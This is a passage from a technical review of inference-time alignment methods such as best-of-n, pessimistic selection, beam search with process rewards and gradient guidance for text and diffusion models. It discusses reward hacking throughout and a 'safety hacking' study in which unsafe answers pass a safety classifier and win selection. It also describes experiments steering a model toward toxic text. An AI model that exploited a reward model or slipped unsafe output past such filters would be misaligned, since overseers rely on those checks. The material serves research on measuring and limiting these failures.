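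### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The pessimistic rule treats all answers with the same score alike, even if one looks normal and another looks strange. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead estimate how unusual each answer is and subtract a penalty from its reward. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary answers from the language model. On familiar text the prediction is accurate, and on unfamiliar text it tends to be wrong. The selection score is

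$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

where $T$ is the reward model's features and $P$ the prediction. The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning in which a large prediction error earns a bonus for exploring something new.

Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the OASST reward model and up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems, so the other two benchmarks test whether it transfers. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, then the accuracy at 512:

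| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised peak accuracy. The result depended on which features the predictor was trained to predict. When it predicted the output of a random network, as in the original exploration technique, accuracy was at most 74.9% with 512 candidates. Making the predictor more accurate did not improve its detection of unusual answers, because it learned to predict their features too.

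Yu and colleagues' headline claims are stronger than these numbers support. They describe accuracy as rising steadily with the number of candidates, but it fell by 1.5 points from its peak. They also report a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy. That figure is relative and appears to compare the combined method's peak accuracy (82.6%) with the reward model's accuracy at 512 candidates (71.5%). When both use 512 candidates, the combined method is 9.6 percentage points more accurate.

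On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model made selection worse there, and although the penalty reduced that harm, a user would do better to drop the reward model altogether. The combined method still lost 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard.

Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah, so the difference between Raymond and David is 100 pounds. The solution the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 defined its variables and worked through numbered steps, but it used half of David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50. It also did not give the final answer in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The predictor can detect an unfamiliar layout, but there is little reason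 to think it detected the reasoning error.

### A safety filter before the reward model

Many systems first discard answers that a safety classifier rejects and then return the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how errors in the two models can combine. The classifier lets a few unsafe answers through, and the reward model may then score them above the safe ones. The paper uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the classifier.

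Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer about 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500. More generally, Wachi and colleagues prove that the system becomes almost certain to select an unsafe answer as $n$ grows if unsafe answers that pass the filter dominate the extreme upper tail of reward scores. This can happen even when the filter rarely makes mistakes and both models have tiny average errors.

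One experiment tested whether real models behave this way by generating 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard filtered the answers, a reward model called Beaver ranked them, and a separate classifier judged whether the chosen answers were safe. The share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With the same answers and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%.

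Greater exposure to unsafe answers can't explain the rise in unsafe selections with Beaver. At 256 candidates, every answer that passed the filter was unsafe in only 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, safe answers were available, but Beaver scored an unsafe one higher. With Skywork, that figure was 5.3%. More search therefore made the system safer or less safe depending on which answers the reward model scored highest.

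Wachi and colleagues also tried a pessimistic rule like the one by Huang and colleagues. The rule limits how far selection can raise the share of unsafe answers above the share that already passes the filter. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than ordinary best-of-n. Pessimism weakens the reward model's influence, which is a drawback when that influence is helpful.

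### Searching one step at a time

A process reward model scores individual steps, so a beam search can use it to drop weak partial solutions early and continue from the best ones. Cobbe and colleagues trained an early scorer of this kind, which predicted after every token whether the solution would be correct. They used it only to rank finished solutions, and it eventually outperformed a verifier trained to judge whole solutions.

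Searching by steps applies much more selection pressure than best-of-n for the same computation. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the search keeps the best of four proposals at each one. It generates 40 steps, the same number as in four complete solutions. Choosing at every step can make a particular solution up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely, compared with at most four times when choosing among four complete solutions. The KL divergence can reach 6.4 nats instead of 0.64, and best-of-n would need almost 1,600 complete solutions to match it.

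Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared best-of-n with beam search on MATH. Their version of best-of-n added up the scores of solutions that reached the same final answer. Beam search was clearly better with a small budget, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse than best-of-n.

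The result depended on how hard the problem was for the base model. On easy problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget increased. On harder ones, it kept its lead, and on the hardest, neither method made much progress. Search can add little when the base model usually solves the problem anyway, and more search mostly amplifies the scorer's mistakes. The risk of amplifying those mistakes can be worth taking when correct solutions are rare.

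Some of the over-optimised solutions ended with repetitive steps that added no information, and others were far too short, with only one or two steps. Both patterns would plausibly score well when each step is checked for errors, since a repeated statement contains no new mistake and a very short solution has few places to make one. The repetitive endings also resemble the recipe that ended in repeated instructions to stir and serve, which a decoder produced under the guidance of a poor prefix scorer.

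The cause of these failures is harder to identify than in best-of-n because, as in token-by-token decoding, the scorer may simply have been inaccurate on unfinished text. Repetitive endings suggest exploitation, because the scorer gave high scores to steps that added nothing.

Wachi and colleagues prove their theorems only for independently drawn answers, but they suspect that step-by-step search would amplify a filter's mistakes even more. Such a search uses no gradients, and the base model still writes every step, but the finished solution may be one that the base model would almost never have written by itself.

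## Reward gradients applied to text

The text methods described so far use a reward only to compare or reweight tokens and answers. Text reward models are differentiable, so a decoder can also compute the reward's gradient, as classifier guidance does for images, but it needs extra steps to turn that gradient into words.

### A gradient doesn't point to a token

A reward model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector stored in a table. The reward is a smooth function of these vectors, and backpropagation gives the direction $g_i$ in which the vector at position $i$ should move to increase the reward. A small move in that direction almost always produces a vector that is not the embedding of any token.

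The gradient can still estimate the effect of a whole substitution. If token $b$ replaces token $a$ at position $i$, the reward changes by approximately

$$R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}} \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top g_i$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position, while testing the substitutions directly takes one reward-model call each.

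Classifier guidance relies on the same straight-line approximation. An image sampler can make the approximation accurate by taking smaller steps, but the distance between two tokens is fixed. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1 and 3, and the reward for embedding $e$ is $2e - e^2$. At token 0 the slope is 2, so the estimated gains from switching to tokens 1 and 3 are 2 and 6. The true gains are 1 and −3, so the token with the highest estimated gain has the lowest reward.

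### Changing activations or relaxing the text

*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), by Dathathri and colleagues (2019), changes the language model's activations rather than changing tokens directly. Before choosing each token, PPLM moves the stored activations for the earlier text a few steps along a classifier's gradient, then recomputes the next-token probabilities and samples as usual. The sampler error comes from the altered activations, which may be ones that no input text would produce. To keep the text fluent, Dathathri and colleagues added a KL penalty and blended in the unmodified probabilities.

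Other methods use a continuous relaxation, which replaces each token with adjustable numbers. SEA (Yuan et al., 2025) starts from a complete response and adjusts its logits, the raw scores for every possible token. It moves them towards higher reward in small gradient steps with added noise, samples tokens from the result and uses the base model to tidy the text. The reward gained before sampling may disappear when the decoder chooses actual tokens.

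Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, found that SEA often produced incoherent text. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model out of 10, and the average grade fell from 8.03 without guidance to 7.34 with SEA. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, SEA raised the same model's accuracy from 44.1% to 49.9% but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's from 39.5% to 30.7%. Lin and Zhang were comparing SEA with their own method, although they tuned SEA's settings too.

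### Guiding a diffusion language model

Masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several rounds, resemble image diffusion more closely. At each step they predict a probability distribution for every masked position. The sampler can use these predictions to fill in all the masks provisionally, which gives the reward model a complete draft to score. An ordinary language model has no complete draft until it finishes generating.

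The draft has its own errors because these models sample the positions independently, as *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) notes. If two masked words should be "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, independent draws produce "New Angeles" a quarter of the time.

The target is the same reward-tilted distribution as before. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that this target does not depend on continuous data, and *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) uses it for text. The method in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement* (2025) also has to predict the future reward of an unfinished sequence. The new difficulty is getting a gradient through the choice of tokens.

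*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) compares two existing ways to compute reward gradients for text. The first gives the reward model the average embedding at each masked position, weighted by the token probabilities. This gradient is exact, but the reward model was not trained on averaged embeddings. The second, used in *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, samples a real token instead, so the reward model gets the kind of input it was trained on. However, the gradient is computed at the sampled token and then applied as if it had been computed at the average.

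Their own method, EntRGi, mixes the two inputs:

$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{average}} + w\,e_{\text{sampled}}, \qquad w = \frac{H}{\log K}$$

Here $K$ is the vocabulary size and $H$ is the entropy of the token distribution, which is 0 when one token is certain and $\log K$ when all are equally likely. The input is therefore close to a sampled token when $H$ is near $\log K$, and when $H$ is near 0, the average is itself close to a real token. In between, the input can be a blend that matches no token, so the method reduces one error but allows some of the other.

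Tejaswi and colleagues tested these methods on Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion language model, using a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each method generated four responses per prompt. An independent 72-billion-parameter judge, LMUnit, graded responses from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. Each cell gives the best proxy reward among the four responses, then the judge's grade:

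| Method | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gradient | 2.99, 4.15 | 1.65, 3.91 | 5.11, 4.02 |
| Average embedding | 3.95, 4.22 | 2.30, 3.97 | 5.45, 4.02 |
| Sampled token | 3.62, 4.22 | 1.87, 3.93 | 5.11, 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91, 4.25 | 2.44, 3.98 | 5.70, 4.04 |

EntRGi raised the proxy reward on all three sets of prompts, and the judge's grade also rose slightly. The gradient took much more computation, because three gradient steps at each of 128 sampling steps require 384 backward passes per response.

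These results used a sampling temperature of 0.7. At 0.1, where responses vary less, the gradient did not always raise the average reward. On RM-Bench, the average reward over four responses fell from 3.02 without guidance to 2.75 with EntRGi, while the best of the four rose from 3.05 to 4.90. Much of the benefit there evidently came from making the responses different enough that picking the best one helped.

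The gradient still helped when the generator and reward model had different vocabularies. LLaDA, a second diffusion language model, shared only about half its tokens with the reward models, and the other tokens contributed no gradient. With the smallest reward model, EntRGi raised LLaDA's best reward on RewardBench 2 from 1.77 to 2.80.

### More gradient steps

Tejaswi and colleagues also increased the number of gradient steps per sampling step from one to five, which makes the steering stronger. The table averages their results over the three sets of prompts for two sizes of reward model:

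| Gradient steps | 0.6B: proxy reward | 0.6B: judge | 1.7B: proxy reward | 1.7B: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.13 | 4.09 | 3.71 | 4.12 |
| 2 | 3.19 | 4.08 | 3.99 | 4.13 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 4.09 | 4.24 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 4.09 | 4.53 | 4.13 |
| 5 | 3.54 | 4.07 | 4.44 | 4.11 |

They write that the judge's grade "collapses" beyond four steps and take this as a sign of overoptimization. With these two reward models, the grade fell by at most 0.09 on the 1-to-5 scale between four and five steps on any set of prompts, with standard errors mostly between 0.02 and 0.05. The proxy reward usually fell at five steps too, which suggests that the optimization was becoming less effective. More clearly, the proxy reward rose substantially between one and four steps while the judge's grade barely changed. That is consistent with some exploitation, but the sweep is too short to show whether stronger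 guidance would make responses worse.

### Correcting the token estimates with particles

Ou, Pani and Li (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting*, use the substitution estimate to propose the next state of a masked diffusion model:

$$q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) \propto p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\exp\big(x_{t-1}^\top \nabla r(x_t)\big)$$

Each token here is a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, so the exponent adds up the estimated effects of the chosen tokens. The formula also includes the language model's probability, which discourages unnatural choices. Ou and colleagues can also run several particles and weight them to correct for the difference between this proposal and the tilted target, as DAS does for images.

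They tested the method by steering a model towards toxic text, which it rarely produces unaided. One toxicity classifier supplied the reward and another served as a held-out check. They measured fluency by perplexity under a separate language model, GPT-2 XL, where lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to that model.

| Method | Particles | Toxic (steering classifier) | Toxic (held-out) | Perplexity |
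|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 121.1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 58.0% | 58.3% | 216.7 |
| Gradient | 4 | 85.0% | 76.3% | 137.8 |
| Gradient | 16 | 98.7% | 88.0% | 121.7 |
| Particles without gradient | 16 | 52.3% | 54.7% | 117.0 |
| SVDD | 16 | 97.5% | 91.0% | 127.7 |

With one particle, the gradient made the text far more toxic but much less fluent. With 16 particles, toxicity rose further and perplexity returned to its unsteered level. The reward was the same in both cases, so sampler error caused most of the lost fluency. Repetition hardly changed, with 91–93% of word pairs distinct under all gradient settings.

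The steering classifier became less reliable as its score rose. Before steering, it flagged less text than the held-out classifier, but with the gradient and 16 particles it flagged about 11 percentage points more. SVDD, which selects among candidates at every step without a gradient, also had a gap of 10 points with eight particles and ended with one of 6.5 points. At similar proxy scores, the gradient therefore didn't clearly exploit the classifier more than selection did. In Singhal and colleagues' image experiment, by contrast, proxy gains from the gradient carried over to other measures much less than gains from best-of-4 did.

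### Intervening only at uncertain tokens

Lin and Zhang's Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO) works with ordinary language models. The model generates text until the entropy of its next-token distribution passes a threshold, which marks the start of a new segment. GGRO then tries up to eight versions of the segment. For each new version, it uses the reward gradient from the previous one to pick a different first token, called a nudging token, and the language model generates the rest. GGRO keeps the version that the reward model scores highest.

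The formula for picking a nudging token doesn't include the language model's own probability, so the gradient can insert a word the model would hardly ever write. The printed formula also has a minus sign, probably a misprint, that would favour the token expected to lower the reward most. GGRO limits the damage by intervening rarely. At the threshold Lin and Zhang used for safety tests, nudging tokens made up about 10% of the text.

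The GGRO paper claims that its method resists reward hacking better than best-of-n. Its tests on MMLU-Pro used 2 to 48 candidates for best-of-n and 1 to 8 versions per segment for GGRO. As computation increased, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, and its reward levelled off.

The result for best-of-n looks like reward hacking, but the test doesn't establish that gradients protect against it. GGRO never chose among more than eight candidates at a time and reached a more moderate reward, so it may have stopped before the decline. Lin and Zhang attribute the resistance partly to choosing among fewer candidates. The test also didn't include GGRO without the gradient, so it can't separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of working in segments.

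A separate comparison does include that version. Removing the gradient lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 54.0% to 52.9%, a difference of about two questions on the 210-question main test. Most of GGRO's improvement over the unguided model's 44.1% therefore seems to come from selection, even though the gradient clearly raised the proxy reward of the candidate segments on 50 MMLU-Pro prompts.

The gradient made a larger difference to safety. Lin and Zhang gave the model harmful requests and started its answers with a phrase agreeing to help. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, classified 38% of the responses as unsafe without the gradient and 26% with it. The model refused 3.6% of harmless requests with GGRO, 6.0% without guidance and 0.4% with best-of-64, so indiscriminate refusal doesn't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that a reward gradient can sometimes improve text by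 a measure it didn't optimise.

Sampling the nudging token from the gradient-based distribution, instead of taking the top token, often produced incoherent words and lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 95% to 89%. The gradient's ranking of tokens is evidently useful at the very top but noisy below it.

### The same method on images and text

Wang and colleagues' trust-region particle method is a rare case of the same algorithm being applied to both images and text. It runs a batch of particles, weights the results by reward and trains a small network to steer the next batch towards paths like the high-reward ones. The trust region limits how far the steering target can move in one round, measured by KL divergence. For images, the network shifts the noise added at each step, and for text it changes the token logits. Because the method doesn't use the reward's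 gradient, the comparison doesn't test gradient guidance.

For images, Wang and colleagues steered by ImageReward, with GenEval and the preference score HPS as held-out measures. Each cell gives ImageReward, GenEval and HPS, in that order:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.233, 0.428, 0.246 | 0.752, 0.551, 0.282 |
| Best of 4 | 0.750, 0.599, 0.267 | 1.094, 0.732, 0.296 |
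| Best of 8 | 0.945, 0.670, 0.276 | 1.195, 0.811, 0.301 |
| Feynman–Kac, 8 particles | 0.930, 0.630, 0.270 | 1.238, 0.723, 0.298 |
| Trust region, 2 rounds of 4 | 0.979, 0.601, 0.270 | 1.275, 0.660, 0.300 |

The trust-region method had the highest proxy reward on both models, but its held-out scores were below those of best-of-8, which used the same number of sampled paths. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because the HPS column reports the best score in each set, which favours larger sets. Compared with best-of-4, the method gained 0.18 to 0.23 points of ImageReward but at most 0.004 points of HPS. GenEval hardly changed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell by 0.07 on SDXL. Most of the extra proxy reward therefore brought no measurable benefit, although every held-out score was better than without steering.

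For text, they used a masked diffusion model and rewarded low perplexity under GPT-2. The trust-region reward also included CoLA, a classifier's score for grammatical acceptability, so CoLA is a held-out measure only for the methods that left it out. The steered methods below each used 48 sampled paths:

| Method | Perplexity | CoLA | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 104.4 | 0.223 | 91.9% |
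| Best of 48 | 44.1 | 0.371 | 85.2% |
| Feynman–Kac | 36.7 | 0.393 | 83.1% |
| Feynman–Kac, CoLA in reward | 31.1 | 0.710 | 82.0% |
| Trust region, CoLA in reward | 29.8 | 0.727 | 77.4% |

Most of the trust-region method's apparent advantage in grammar comes from adding CoLA to the reward. When both methods used the same kind of reward, the trust-region method was only slightly better than Feynman–Kac steering on both scores, and its text was more repetitive.

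When Wang and colleagues used a different language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to calculate the perplexity reward, Feynman–Kac steering reduced perplexity to 10.2 and raised the held-out CoLA score to 0.564. Yet some of the text was gibberish, including a continuation of "The city" that was mostly broken words and repeated years. The sampler found text that the scorer wrongly rated as fluent, without using a gradient or changing the generator. The average CoLA score rose despite these failures, so a held-out average can miss reward hacking in individual responses.

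In text scored by GPT-2, Feynman–Kac steering beat best-of-n on both perplexity and held-out CoLA with the same number of samples. In images, it had lower GenEval and HPS scores than best-of-n with eight samples on both models. The rewards also differed between text and images, so the medium may not be the cause of the different results.

Ou and colleagues test the same gradient proposal on text and images, though their images are also discrete. They steered a model of black-and-white handwritten digits towards a chosen digit. The gradient proposal alone raised the reward but produced poor images, while adding particles gave better ones. They describe the gradient proposal as "more prone to reward hacking" because it departs from the ideal proposal. Under this report's definitions, that departure is sampler error, which explains why extra particles improved both the digits and the text.

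The digit experiments had another failure that is relevant to text, because a masked diffusion model normally can't change a pixel or token once it has filled it in. If the reward's influence grew too slowly, early pixels could form part of the wrong digit, and the final image was corrupted despite a high reward. A sampler that could mask pixels again was much less sensitive to this timing.

### Does discreteness protect text?

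Because text is made of discrete tokens, an adversarial change to it can't consist of many tiny, invisible edits, as it can in an image. A 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 pixel values, so if an invisible change to each one raised the score by 0.0001, the total gain would be almost 20 points. To match that, a 128-token response would need an average gain of about 0.15 points per token, even if every token changed, and a reader would see each substitution.

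Discrete tokens also make the gradient less useful to an attacker, because a high score at a point between tokens may drop when actual tokens are chosen. A particle method can score the actual tokens and discard candidates whose scores have dropped, which helps explain why gradients work better with selection.

Reward models can still be inaccurate on discrete text. They can overrate gibberish made of ordinary tokens and react strongly to small rewordings that preserve the meaning. The repeated years in Wang and colleagues' experiment show that a sampler can reach overrated text through selection alone.

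A similar problem occurs in DNA design, where the vocabulary is even smaller, with only four letters. In results that Ou and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, classifier guidance raised the predicted activity of DNA sequences from 0.17 to 3.30. A separate classifier tested for another desired property, whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell. It accepted 1.5% of sequences before guidance and none afterwards. The two goals were compatible, since Ou and colleagues' learned proposal with eight particles reached an activity of 6.35 and an acceptance rate of 95.8%. Being limited to whole-letter changes did not prevent classifier guidance from raising its proxy without achieving the other goal.

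Discrete tokens rule out the invisible changes that make image classifiers so easy to fool. Otherwise, they mainly make reward exploits harder to find, and that protection may weaken as samplers get better at converting gradients into tokens.
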